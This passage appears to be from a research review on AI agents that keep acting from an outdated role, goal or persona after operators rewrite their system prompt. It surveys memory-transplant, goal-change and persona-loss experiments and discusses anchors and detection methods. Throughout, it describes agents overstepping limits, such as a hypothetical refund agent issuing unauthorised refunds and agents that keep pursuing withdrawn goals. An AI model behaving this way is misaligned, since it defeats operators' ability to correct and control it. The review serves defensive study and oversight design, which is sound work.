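| The merge becomes another record to copy | Wrong outputs in memory lead to more wrong outputs | Unauthorised actions spread in the same way |

The second step is the least certain. Menon and colleagues came closest to testing it when they replaced the goal in the system prompt but left the agent's earlier actions in the context. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept to the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on. The experiment changed a goal, not a role, and the old actions were in the conversation rather than in retrieved records. Even so, the result suggests that whether an agent adopts the change depends heavily on its model.

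Approving and reviewing also share most of their steps, which makes this kind of role change harder than swapping one goal for its opposite. The agent still has to read the code, run the tests and look for mistakes, and it can learn to do all of that well from the old records. Only the last step is wrong, so an agent that copies the whole record will do a good review and then merge the change.

In the third step, the agent's report of "approved and merged" would be true, which may help the company. Priya could notice the problem by reading the report, if someone sends it to her and she knows the agent is no longer supposed to merge. In the tool experiment where the calendar dropped the participants, by contrast, the agent's report was false, and the user had no reason to doubt it.

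The fourth step can also help the company. If the agent handles its first few reviews correctly, their records will end with "Left comments for Priya", and later searches can return those as examples too. The early tasks after a role change therefore have a disproportionate effect, because each one adds an example of either the new role or the old one.

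## Experiments that change the role and keep the memory

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives an agent a duty, takes it away and tests whether memory brings it back. But several researchers have rewritten the description or goal in an agent's system prompt, kept its memory or history, and measured how far its behaviour changed. These experiments are the most direct evidence on outdated roles, although they concern an agent's manner, personality or goals rather than its authority. Choi and colleagues instead kept the instructions the same and passed the history to a new model. The case of "Paul" studied by Fraile Navarro also differs, because the persona dropped out of the system prompt and no new one replaced it.

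### Restoring an edited self-description

Tallam's first experiment began with an agent whose self-description told it to be careful, ask clarifying questions and be open about what it didn't know. Tallam replaced this description with one that told it to be concise and decisive and to minimize caveats. The agent then built up a memory from a user's repeated requests for fast, confident answers. Finally, Tallam restored the original description and kept the memory. The edited description is the outdated role here, and the restored one is the current role.

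The agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini and answered five questions in each of four conditions. One question was about a security patch that fixed a serious vulnerability but might break a large customer's system, and asked what the team should do in the next 30 minutes. Another model, gpt-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7 for how strongly they showed the decisive manner of the edited description. Three of the conditions are needed to measure how much of that manner remained:

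| Condition | Average score for the edited manner |
|---|---|
| Original description (control) | 2.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 |

The residual ratio is the share of the shift that remains after the restoration:

residual ratio = (restored − control) / (edited with memory − control) = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

A ratio of 0 would mean that the agent had fully returned to its original behaviour, and a ratio of 1 would mean that restoring the description had no effect. About two thirds of the shift remained. The judge also scored how well the answers matched the current description, and that score fell from 7.0 to 3.6 after the restoration.

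The 0.68 ratio is imprecise. With only five questions, changing the score of one restored answer by two points would move the ratio by 0.08. The edited agent also reached the top of the scale, so the original shift may have been larger than measured. If the scale had gone higher and the edited agent had scored 8.0, the same restored score would give a ratio of 0.57.

The content of the memory is a bigger problem. In one message, the user asked the agent to remember that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness in the first response". Restoring the self-description did not withdraw this standing preference. The agent may have kept answering quickly because the user still wanted quick answers, even if it no longer took the edited description into account. Similarly, a refund agent might keep issuing refunds because its manager had told it many times that the shop wanted complaints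 closed fast.

Testing an agent that received the same messages but never had the edited description would distinguish between these explanations. If it also scored about 5.4, the user's messages alone would explain the result. The experiment shows that restoring one piece of text may not restore an agent's behaviour when other text encourages different behaviour, but it doesn't show that the agent was following its old self-description.

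### The follow-up pilot

In April 2026, Tallam ran a pilot to test whether the pattern would appear in models from two companies when no model judged the answers. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered ten questions about operational security three times in each of four conditions, for a total of 240 answers.

Tallam compared each answer with the control answer to the same question, mainly by the distance between their embeddings (1 minus their cosine similarity). Because the control answer has a distance of zero from itself, the residual ratio becomes simpler:

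residual ratio = distance when restored / distance when edited with memory

The average ratio was 0.784 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.796 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Two days before the run, Tallam had decided a larger study would be worthwhile if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval was above 0.30 for both models. The lower ends were 0.719 and 0.744. A ratio based on the number of character changes needed to turn one answer into the other was higher, at 0.917 and 0.954, but that measure is sensitive to answer length.

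These ratios look like strong evidence that behaviour persists, but the underlying distances suggest otherwise:

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini: distance | GPT-4o-mini: characters per answer | Claude Haiku 4.5: distance | Claude Haiku 4.5: characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description (control) | 0 | 1,580 | 0 | 1,726 |
| Edited description, no memory | 0.153 | 508 | 0.130 | 1,530 |
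| Edited description, with memory | 0.196 | 318 | 0.184 | 818 |
| Original restored, memory kept | 0.149 | 575 | 0.145 | 1,143 |

The edit alone moved the answers about as far from the control as the restored description with memory did. Two answers can also each be 0.15 from the control but differ from it in unrelated ways, so a large distance after the restoration doesn't mean that the agent was still answering as it did after the edit. Comparing the restored answers with the edited ones would have tested this directly.

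Every agent also had the same memory, which held 50 short technical questions and answers, written in advance, on subjects such as software tools and version numbers. Tallam chose neutral material so that the memory would not steer the models towards particular answers. The memory therefore contained no record of the edited role, so such a record can't explain why the models' answers differed from the control after the original description was restored.

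Tallam suggests one explanation, which is that the models copied the short style of the brief answers in memory. With the original description restored, GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 575 characters, about a third of the control's 1,580. If so, this is another case of a model imitating its records, though these records had nothing to do with a role.

Tallam points out that the pilot cannot identify memory as the cause, partly because no condition restored the description and also cleared the memory. The models keep nothing between calls, so an agent with the original description and an empty memory would receive exactly the same input as the control, and any difference between them would come from randomness in the models' answers. Adding this condition would therefore help estimate how much of the measured distance is noise, but it would not distinguish the effect of old role records from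 that of any other added text.

Tallam's planned larger study includes a condition better suited to this, which replaces the memory with inert text of the same length. The plan calls for 2,700 answers from three models in six conditions. Tallam's paper describes the design and the public deposit of its materials on Zenodo, a research archive, but gives no results. If the study uses the same neutral questions and answers, it could show whether they affect a model more than inert text does. It still could not measure the effect of old role records, because neither the questions and answers nor the inert text would contain any.

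### Combining one agent's persona with another's memory

Memories that agents write themselves allow a better test. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated world in which 50 agents, all running on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, could post, send private messages and join group chats. Each agent had a fixed persona in its system prompt and a memory it wrote as it went along, but no assigned task.

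The researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to one world. They regularly saved copies of all the agents and tested the copies outside the world, so the tests could not affect it. The copies also let them combine one agent's persona with another's memory, which they did for the authoritarian agent and each of twenty ordinary agents at ten points in the simulation.

Each combination completed 40 tasks that yielded 105 measures of personality and behaviour. Alisch and colleagues then calculated how far it was from the average ordinary agent, on a scale where 1 is the farthest point that the authoritarian agent reached:

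| Persona | Memory | Distance from the average ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

They say each kind of transplant moved an agent about 60 percent of the way towards its donor. The memory transplant moved it farther in 15 of the 20 pairs, but the average difference was only 0.037, so it is safer to conclude that persona and memory mattered about equally.

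The combination of an ordinary persona and an authoritarian memory resembles a role change. It is what an operator would get by giving the authoritarian agent an ordinary persona and leaving its memory alone. Tallam's ratio can be applied to these figures:

(0.604 − 0.187) / (0.898 − 0.187) = 0.59

By this measure, the agent would keep 59 percent of its distance from the ordinary agents after the change of persona. In the opposite case, an ordinary agent that receives an authoritarian persona but keeps its own memory stops 0.331 short of the full authoritarian agent, or 47 percent of the gap. The measures are too different for a close comparison with Tallam's 0.68, but in both experiments roughly half or more of the old behaviour remained.

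This experiment avoids the main weakness of Tallam's pilot. Agents with an ordinary persona and an ordinary memory also had text written by an agent in a simulated world, so extra text alone can't explain the authoritarian memory's large effect, and its content must have mattered. Alisch and colleagues excluded the starting point from these averages because the memories were still empty then, and an agent's persona alone determined how it behaved. An agent with a new persona and an empty memory is also the control missing in Lisa's case.

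However, all twenty pairs involved the same authoritarian agent, whose persona was extreme. Results varied more when its persona was combined with twenty different memories than when its memory was combined with twenty different personas. Using a different agent in its place might therefore give quite different figures. The experiment also used only one model.

The harness automatically inserted a snapshot of each agent's memory, so the test is better evidence of whether agents follow old records than of how often they see them. An agent that has to search for old records would see them only some of the time, which should reduce their effect. The personas also described the agent's character and gave it no authority over anyone. A persona can blend with a memory to produce a moderately authoritarian agent, but when the refund agent has an instruction to leave refunds to Dana, it either issues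 the refund on a given complaint or doesn't.

### Transplants in a running world

Agents may answer test questions differently from how they act, so Alisch and colleagues also put transplanted agents back into the simulation. They restarted the world from its final state three times and let it run for 24 hours. One restart changed nothing. In another, an ordinary agent kept its persona but received the authoritarian agent's memory and conversation history. The remaining restart did the reverse. The table shows what the two agents did, with "state" meaning memory and conversation history together:

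| State | Persona | Turns | Platform actions | Reads | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 43 | 49 | 52 | 4 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 43 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The authoritarian agent had already fallen silent before the restart. When the ordinary agent received its state, it fell silent too, although its persona had not changed. It still wrote a short narration on each turn before deciding to do nothing. All 45 of these narrations were closer in wording to the unchanged authoritarian agent's than to the ordinary agent's. When the authoritarian agent received the ordinary agent's state instead, all 43 of its narrations were closer to the ordinary agent's.

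Silence is a fairly easy habit to copy, so this pair is weak evidence about more complicated behaviour. The reverse swap also had only a partial effect. The authoritarian agent became active again when given the ordinary agent's state, but it took only 4 actions, compared with the ordinary agent's 49. Its persona may have held it back, or the difference may be due to chance. There is no way to tell, because each combination was run only once.

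A swap between two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, is more informative. Before the swap, Jacquelynn had one regular partner. Without the swap, Jacquelynn sent 53 messages directed at particular agents, all to that partner. With Leonard's memory and history, Jacquelynn sent 1,148, of which 10 percent went to that partner and 37 percent to Leonard's former partners.

Other agents also responded to the change. Mary, Leonard's regular partner, sent Leonard 574 directed messages in the unchanged world. After the swap, Mary sent Leonard none and sent 30 to Jacquelynn, who now had Leonard's state. Something similar could happen after a role change. If Lisa still writes to the Claudes like a manager, they may keep answering as subordinates, and their replies would give Lisa further reason to manage them.

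Some of the behaviour stayed with the account. Leonard still followed Mary, so he kept receiving Mary's posts and answered them with 272 messages. Leonard would previously have posted in public, but these were direct messages in Jacquelynn's style. Account settings can keep an old pattern going even when an agent's memory has changed completely, much as a tool registry can preserve an old role.

The researchers also exchanged only the personas of Leonard and Jacquelynn and left their memories and histories in place. This is the closest of their live tests to rewriting SOUL.md. They placed each result between the agent's own behaviour and the donor's:

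index = (after the transplant − agent unchanged) / (donor unchanged − agent unchanged)

An index of 0 means the agent behaved as it would have without the transplant, and an index of 1 means it behaved like its donor.

| Behaviour | Index after swapping memory and history | Index after swapping personas |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Reads per hour | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Choice of direct messages over posts | 0.93 | 0.13 |
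| Wording of the narration | 0.59 | −0.9 |
| Personality traits expressed in the text | 0.53 | −0.05 |

A new persona changed how active the agents were but had little effect on how they communicated or on the traits they expressed. An operator who looked only at activity might conclude that the agent had adopted its new persona. However, the averages come from only four agents for the swaps of memory and history, and two for the swaps of personas. Some values could not be calculated for the quiet pair, and one agent had an index of 4.7 for its message rate, which means the rate moved nearly five times as far as needed to match the donor's.

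These live tests moved memory and conversation history together, so they can't isolate the effect of memory. The conversation may account for much of the effect. In the tool experiments by Xu and colleagues, outdated experience did more than twice as much harm when it was in the conversation as when it came from retrieved notes. The live results therefore apply best to an operator who changes a role partway through a long session. A new session would leave only the memory, and Alisch and colleagues tested memory alone only outside the running world.

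### Changing a goal midway

A goal is closer to a role than a personality is, because it determines what an agent should do. Menon and colleagues changed an agent's goal partway through their stock-trading simulation. The agent spent 15 steps trying to maximise profit. The researchers then edited the original system prompt to make the goal minimising carbon emissions, left the rest of the context unchanged and ran ten more steps. Some models kept pursuing the old goal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched only when its extended reasoning was on.

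The agents nearly always pursued one goal or the other completely, unlike the transplanted agents, which ended up in between. An average across several models or runs could therefore hide that some agents had fully adopted a new role and others had ignored it.

The agents' written reasoning helps explain the split. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning ranked the stocks by growth and put more money into the ones it already owned. It did not consider emissions. The version with extended reasoning checked the emissions, wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" and decided to sell its high-emission stocks.

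That agent reached the right decision through a false belief about its past. Its earlier trades had been correct under its goal at the time, but the edited prompt did not indicate that the goal had changed. A refund agent in the same position might treat its authorised refunds from March as mistakes, and perhaps apologise for them or try to reverse them. If the new role description stated when the role changed, the agent could at least make sense of its records.

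The test may overstate how strongly agents hold on to an old goal. Throughout the simulation, stakeholders sent messages arguing against the agent's current goal, so after the goal changed from profit to cutting emissions, they argued for profit. An agent that kept maximising profit may have been responding to these messages as well as to its own history. The researchers also didn't test the opposite change. Some models may choose profit over cutting emissions whatever their earlier goal was, and starting with emissions would have shown whether they did.

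In another test by Menon and colleagues, the system prompt described both goals from the start and told the agent to switch from one to the other when it reached a target. Most newer models detected when to switch, but some did not complete the change. Qwen3-235B correctly wrote that profit was now its only objective. It called two of its old low-emission stocks "prime candidates for sale" but kept them because it had received no explicit order to sell, although its instructions told it to use all available funds for the new goal.

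Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had introduced this design with earlier models. They measured whether agents bought stocks that suited the old goal and whether they failed to sell the ones they already had. The failure to sell was consistently larger. After the change, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely stocks that suited the new goal, but it kept more of its old ones the longer it had pursued the old goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought stocks for the old goal in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

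Agents may similarly adopt a new role for new work and neglect what is left over from the old one. The refund agent could draft a recommendation for every new complaint but leave a scheduled job paying out old claims. Clearer instructions sometimes help. When Menon and colleagues had models take over from an agent that had drifted, GPT-5-mini followed its goal reliably only if the prompt said that the budget included existing investments. This clarification made little or no difference for most of the other models.

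Arike and colleagues also tested why agents were worse at switching goals after spending longer on the old one. To check whether the system prompt had become too distant, they replaced the whole first phase with a meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these random replies, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past turns.

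The evidence for copying is only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random strings can't buy any stocks, which counts as maximum drift in this test even though the agent is not pursuing its old goal. The test with filler text, a kind of control that Tallam's pilot lacked, is more useful here because it makes it unlikely that context length alone keeps agents pursuing an old goal.

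When Arike and colleagues asked the agents to state their goal at the end of a run, GPT-4o mini usually named the wrong one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. The newer models in the later study more often identified the current goal correctly but failed to carry it out fully. Asking agents to state their goal would have revealed many of the earlier failures, but would miss cases like Qwen's unsold stocks.

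### The comparison that would settle the question

Across these experiments, changing the system prompt often left part of an agent's earlier behaviour in place. The offline transplants by Alisch and colleagues are the best evidence that memory alone can cause this, and the goal changes show that an agent can keep pursuing an old objective. None of these experiments combines the two by giving an agent stored records of an old duty and a system prompt that has withdrawn it.

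Such a test would give every agent the same new role description, the same tools and the same tasks, and vary only the memory. Dabas and colleagues used this kind of design for personal preferences. For the refund agent, it could look like this, with invented results:

| Memory | Unauthorised refunds per 100 complaints |
|---|---|
| Empty | 4 |
| Neutral records of the same length | 6 |
| Records of similar complaints handled in the new role | 2 |
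| Records of similar complaints handled in the old role | 24 |

The four refunds with an empty memory would show how often the model oversteps without past records. The old role records would produce 18 more refunds per 100 complaints than the neutral records, and this difference is the effect of what the old records contain. They would produce 20 more than an empty memory, but two of those would come from having extra text in the context. The records from the new role would show how far good examples can reduce the model's own tendency to overstep.

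Each agent would have to start a new session, so that only the memory carried over. Researchers could then run the test once with the agent's normal search and once with an old role record placed in every context. Suppose the old records caused 30 extra refunds per 100 complaints when they were always present, and 18 with normal search. The model would then follow an old record about 30 percent of the time when one was in its context, and normal search would have retrieved an old record in about 60 percent of tasks. The search logs could confirm the 60 percent figure.

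The test should also change the role in both directions, for example from approving refunds to drafting recommendations and back again. Otherwise a model that tends to issue refunds whatever its role would look like one that is still following its old role.

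## How far restating the current role protects an agent

The simplest defence against an outdated role is to put the current one in the context on every turn, as OpenClaw does with SOUL.md. An operator can use this defence without first finding every old record. But old records can still enter the context, so restating the current role helps only if the model follows it when an old one is also present.

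### When the role drops out of the prompt

The value of repeating a role is clearest in an agent that lost it. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, running on a version of OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.5, received an ordinary greeting from its user through Discord. It answered that it had no direct access to Discord and referred to Paul as someone else. The harness had been waking the agent with automated "heartbeat" messages so it could check for work, and Fraile Navarro at first suspected that these had gradually displaced the persona.

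Experiments ruled this out, because the agent passed all 46 tests, including a word-for-word replay of the original conversation, as long as the persona stayed in the system prompt. The fault was in the harness, which sent the persona when it started a session but left it out when it resumed one. In one test session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, although the conversation history was complete.

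Fraile Navarro then ran 40 sessions that reproduced this fault and 20 in which the harness sent the persona on every turn. Each session contained 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats, followed by the original greeting. The agent failed if it replied with the heartbeat's code for "nothing to do", didn't recognise that the user was talking to it on Discord, or treated Paul as someone else. It failed in 37 of the 40 sessions with the fault and in none of the other 20. It failed in all ten sessions with the fault and a single heartbeat, and more heartbeats did not raise the failure rate.

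Restoring the persona worked immediately. When the harness restored the persona on the same turn as the greeting, the agent answered normally in all 10 sessions. In five other conversations, the agent spoke of Paul as someone else on one turn, then as itself on the next, after the persona was restored.

Conversation history could sometimes replace the anchor. None of the 20 agents that had just talked with a person, in a conversation full of detail about Paul, treated Paul as someone else after the persona disappeared. A heartbeat both mentions little about Paul and comes from a machine, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences made the persona easier to lose.

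The agents could also seem to recover when they hadn't. In the original incident, the user replied, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the agent went back to chatting as Paul. The same reply restored normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. One agent dismissed it, writing, "Still a conversation between [the user] and Paul — not for me."

In these and later sessions, Fraile Navarro asked agents that had recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had kept the persona throughout. The rules for classifying answers changed after coders disagreed about replies that mentioned both Paul and Claude, but the original rules gave similar counts of 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.

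The greeting addressed the agent as Paul, which helped reveal the problem. When Fraile Navarro removed the name from the greeting, none of ten agents without the persona spoke of Paul as someone else, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked. A user who never asked would have had no reason to suspect that the persona was missing.

All these agents fell back to the default assistant persona that the model had learned in training. Paul had no earlier assigned role to return to. The experiment therefore shows that an anchor can keep a model from reverting to its default, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 in one harness, but it doesn't test whether an anchor works against records of a role that an operator has replaced.

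An agent could still return to an old role if its harness sends the current role only when a session begins. Suppose the refund agent received "You draft refund recommendations for Dana to approve" only at that point. On later turns, the March logs might be the most specific description of its job left in its context. OpenClaw now sends the persona on every turn by default, but older versions and a legacy setting still have this fault.

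### Reminders in long sessions

Ding and colleagues tested an anchor, a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens, on models that had lost some of their usual assistant manner during long coding sessions. The harness inserted it once, just before the next question. In one message, the user reminded the model that it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and no opinions about the user. In the other, the user asked for commands on a single line without commentary and gave an example. The anchor raised the score for assistant manner close to the maximum of 3 in nearly all the models tested, including some that had hardly drifted.

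That last result suggests that the anchor does more than undo drift. To find out how much its content mattered, Ding and colleagues compared it with placebos, exchanges of the same shape about unrelated subjects. They used ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5:

| Text inserted | Average score for assistant manner |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
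| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions before the session and again before the question, with no example | 2.99 |

The best placebo produced a little under half of the anchor's improvement, so the rest probably came from the anchor's content. But that content nearly gave the model the answers. One question was what kind of code the model found most beautiful, and the anchor had just stated that the model had no aesthetic preferences. A role reminder may work as well as the anchor when it names the exact decision the agent is about to make, and less well when the agent has to infer what the role implies.

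The content of the inserted exchange made almost no difference to whether the model followed an output format. In 20 sessions, Ding and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 for output in four strict formats that the anchor had not demonstrated, such as a table with an exact header. The model complied 82.1 percent of the time with nothing inserted, 90.2 percent with the anchor and 89.4 percent with the placebo about unit conversions. A short, orderly exchange seems to have been enough to raise compliance.

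This benefit also faded. With the anchor, compliance was 95.0 percent immediately after the harness inserted it and 85.4 percent about 100 messages later, close to the 82.1 percent without it. The improvement in manner lasted much better over a similar number of messages, and repeating the anchor every 30 messages added little. An operator can't assume one reminder will affect every part of an agent's behaviour for equally long.

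The anchor's two messages also had different effects. With only the reminder that they were assistants, models recovered their manner but followed the single-line format only about 30 percent of the time. With only the example, they followed the format about 95 percent of the time but did not recover their manner. The refund agent might likewise need both a statement of its new role and a short example of a complaint that ends with a recommendation to Dana. The statement alone might change how the agent describes its job more than how it handles a parcel.

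Four Claude models scored between 0.15 and 0.43 points higher with the identity reminder in a recent user message than in the system prompt. The difference was small because the reminder worked well in both places. Ding and colleagues suggest that recent exchanges influence a model more than an unchanging system prompt does.

The researchers also repeated the session's original goal word for word. The score for manner then drifted back towards the level it had with no reminder. We can learn little from this about whether restating a goal or duty works, because the score measured whether the model sounded like an assistant. A model that has a favourite programming language may sound less like an assistant, but it can still pursue its goal faithfully.

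### Putting the current rule beside the task

The tool experiments by Xu and colleagues come closer to a change of duties, because the agent's earlier work showed it doing the same kind of task in a way that had stopped being right. They tried several ways of correcting agents that had outdated experience in the conversation. The first set of tests used complete documentation:

| Added to the agent's context | Success | Model calls per task |
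|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 |
| Notice that the service had changed | 50% | 3.9 |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation first | 29% | 4.0 |
| Documentation in the system prompt | 54% | 3.5 |
| Documentation in the tool description | 55% | 3.6 |
| Documentation in the user's message | 99% | 2.9 |
| Instruction to check the stored result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 |

The notice gave the date of the update and referred the agent to the documentation, but few agents consulted it. A similar notice of a role change, such as "Your role changed on 1 May; see the staff handbook", could easily have as little effect.

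Where the correct information appeared mattered far more than whether the agent had it. The same documentation raised success by 8 percentage points in the system prompt and by 53 in the user's message. Every agent followed an instruction to read the documentation when it appeared next to the request, and 99 percent succeeded.

The instruction to read the documentation made the results worse when it was in the system prompt. Agents followed it in 98 percent of the earlier tasks but only 4 percent of the later ones. They may have skipped the documentation because they had already read it, although it had since changed, but Xu and colleagues did not establish the reason.

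This is a reason for caution about relying on SOUL.md, which is also in the system prompt. The comparison isn't exact, because documentation describes how a tool works, while a role description tells the agent what to do. An agent may give more weight to "Do not issue refunds" than to a list of field names. Still, a harness could also add the relevant sentence of the role description to each complaint, such as "Draft a recommendation for Dana; do not issue the refund."

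The system prompt may be a better place to restate the current role when the outdated experience is there too. Agents with outdated notes in the system prompt succeeded 72 percent of the time. Adding the current documentation next to the notes raised this to 89 percent, while labelling the notes with the service version they came from raised it only to 77 percent. If the same holds for role records, putting the current role beside the old ones should help more than adding dates to them.

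Reminders add work even when nothing has changed. When the agent's experience was still valid, telling it to read the documentation increased model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 per task and the text sent to the model by 40 percent. A one-sentence role reminder would add much less work, because the agent would have nothing to look up.

A reminder also can't make up for missing information. When the documentation gave a number's range but not its meaning, the instruction beside the request again made every agent read the documentation, but success rose only from 23 to 25 percent. A new role description that says "Dana now oversees refunds" is similarly incomplete. The agent could read it carefully and still conclude that it may issue small refunds itself.

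Checking the result also helped when documentation was incomplete, raising success to 69 percent. It took 10.6 model calls per task, compared with 3.1 for agents whose experience was valid. With complete documentation, the figures were 6.5 and 2.9, so checking more than doubled the calls in both cases. The agents still used the old form first, then read back what the service had stored and corrected it.

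Xu and colleagues also had the service return the stored object after every change, whether or not the agent requested it. This raised success from 45 to 79 percent. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received an object that was plainly wrong and did nothing about it.

Checking the result would help less when an agent acts on an outdated role. Reading back a calendar event without participants exposes the error because the event doesn't match the user's request. But a refund that the agent had no authority to issue still matches what the customer wanted. To catch that error, the agent would have to compare the refund with its current role as well as the request before the money left the account.

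### Retrieving the role from a separate store

A long role description is awkward to repeat beside every request. Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025), in *ID-RAG*, propose keeping an agent's identity in its own store and retrieving only the parts that matter for the current decision. The store is a graph of short facts, such as one linking Alice to conservative politics. At each step, the agent works as follows:

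1. It retrieves memories related to what has just happened.
2. A model reads them and chooses which kinds of identity facts to look for, such as values or political beliefs.
3. A search returns matching facts from the graph, and the harness turns them into plain sentences.
4. The agent receives these sentences together with its memories and decides what to do.

The test simulated a seven-step mayoral election with two candidates, Alice and Bob. The comparison agents used Park and colleagues' design and had to infer who they were from their general memory. Another group received the whole graph at every step.

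At each step, the agents answered 20 questions about their identity, and an embedding model scored how similar their answers were to the correct ones. With GPT-4o mini, retrieval modestly raised the scores at the last step, from 0.51 to 0.58 for Alice and from 0.52 to 0.60 for Bob. Because the agents could search the graph during the quiz, the scores partly measure whether an agent can look up an answer stored for it.

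Actions are a more direct measure of whether an agent keeps to its role. Platnick and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate from 1 to 10 how well each action fitted the agent's identity. With both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Alice's actions were rated a better fit with retrieval, and better still with the whole graph. The third model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored about 9 under every condition, but mainly because its agents kept repeating the same conversations, so an agent can apparently score well while doing very little.

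More identity text did not always help. GPT-4o mini averaged 524 minutes to complete the simulation without the graph, 409 with the whole graph and 218 with only selected facts from it. GPT-4o was fastest with the whole graph. The extra text may have hindered GPT-4o mini because it is the weaker model, but each figure comes from only four runs.

A separate store would give an operator one obvious place to change a role. But Platnick and colleagues wrote the graphs by hand and never changed them. They also generated the agents' starting memories from the same descriptions, so memory and identity agreed from the beginning. If the refund agent's operator updated its graph on 1 May, the agent would still retrieve the March refunds first and base its query for identity facts on them.

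Selecting parts of a role can also leave out a fact the agent needs, a risk that a fixed prompt avoids. A search prompted by a late parcel might return facts about couriers and customer service but miss the one about Dana's approval. The graphs in the experiment had only 16 and 17 nodes, about as much text as a short SOUL.md, so an operator could include everything. With a longer role description, it would be safer to keep the limits on the agent's authority in every context and retrieve only the rest. Platnick and colleagues also suggest checking each proposed action against the identity graph and blocking any that contradict it, but they left this for future work.

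### When the prompt and the memory disagree

The Paul experiments suggest that almost nothing overrides the system prompt. In live transplants by Alisch and colleagues, however, an ordinary agent that kept its persona in the system prompt fell silent after it received the authoritarian agent's memory and conversation history. They conclude that transplanted agents "disregarded their persona", and warn that a safety constraint in a persona may weaken as an agent's memory changes.

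"Disregarded" is slightly too strong. When one of the more active agents received another's memory and history, its wording moved towards the other agent's but stayed closer to its own. The persona seems to have still influenced how the agent wrote somewhat, while the memory and history had more influence over what it did and whom it wrote to.

The two studies used different models, Claude Opus 4.5 for Paul and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B for the transplants, which could explain much of the difference in their results. In the portfolio experiments by Menon and colleagues, another Qwen model was among the most susceptible to an inherited history. Nobody has run the Paul test on the Qwen model or the transplants on Claude.

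The histories probably matter more. Paul's history was his own, and the heartbeats contained little about who the agent was. The prompt therefore had to overcome only the model's tendency to identify as Claude, and most of the conversation supported the prompt. In the transplants, the prompt had to overcome another agent's notes and conversations, which all supported a different identity. A changed role is much more like the transplants. The only hint of how well Paul's anchor would work after a role change comes from the five conversations in which the agent returned to being Paul, where the contrary history was a single turn.

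The studies also measured different things. Fraile Navarro mostly recorded who the agent took itself to be, while Alisch and colleagues counted actions and messages in the live tests. An agent could give its own name correctly and still spend the day doing nothing, like the agent whose memory it had received. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the offline tests, replacing only the memory changed the agents' answers to personality questions about as much as replacing the persona did.

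The prompts also differed in how much behavior they ruled out. An agent told that it is Paul contradicts its prompt if it says that Paul is someone else. The ordinary agents had a personality but no task, so an agent could stay silent for a day without breaking any instruction. "You draft refund recommendations for Dana to approve" is more like the Paul prompt, because issuing a refund clearly conflicts with it. An operator can make the conflict even clearer by adding "You may not issue refunds, including for late parcels."

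Other content in memory can outweigh even a clear prompt. In Tallam's first experiment, restoring the careful self-description barely made the answers more careful. The judge scored the original agent 7.0 for thoroughness. The score fell to 3.8 with the edited description and its memory, and rose only to 4.0 after the restoration. The scores for acknowledging uncertainty were the same.

The user's remembered requests for speed may explain this just as well as the old self-description. If the refund agent remembers a similar request from its manager, repeating that Dana approves refunds would not withdraw that request. The new role description would also have to say that speed no longer justifies paying a customer without Dana's approval.

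## Detecting an agent that acts from an old role

After rewriting an agent's role, an operator still has to check whether the agent acts on the new one. Asking the agent isn't enough, because in the Paul experiments an agent could go back to chatting as Paul while still taking Paul to be someone else. The operator can get better evidence from the agent's memory store, a log of what reached its context, replays that leave out particular records, and the agent's actions.

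### Searching the store

The simplest check is a text search for the old title and duties, but it can miss records left by the old role. In the refund agent's case, none of the six records contains "approve refunds" or "$200". A search for "refund" would find all six, but it would also return every complaint the agent has handled correctly since 1 May, and someone would have to read them all.

Role examples are easier to find by searching for actions than for wording. If the harness logs tool calls in a fixed format, the operator can list every session in which the agent called the payment tool, regardless of how the agent described the call. This wouldn't help with Lisa, which managed the Claudes through ordinary messages.

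Embeddings can find paraphrases, so the operator could write a few examples of each role and look for records closer to the old examples than to the new ones. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) uses a similar method to detect persona drift in coding agents, comparing text with positive and negative examples. Its detection score rose from 0.51, about as good as guessing, to 0.92 out of 1, mainly because of better examples rather than a better embedding model. For the refund agent, good examples would probably be whole complaints, some ending in a payment and others in a recommendation to Dana. Short statements would work less well because embeddings can miss a "not".

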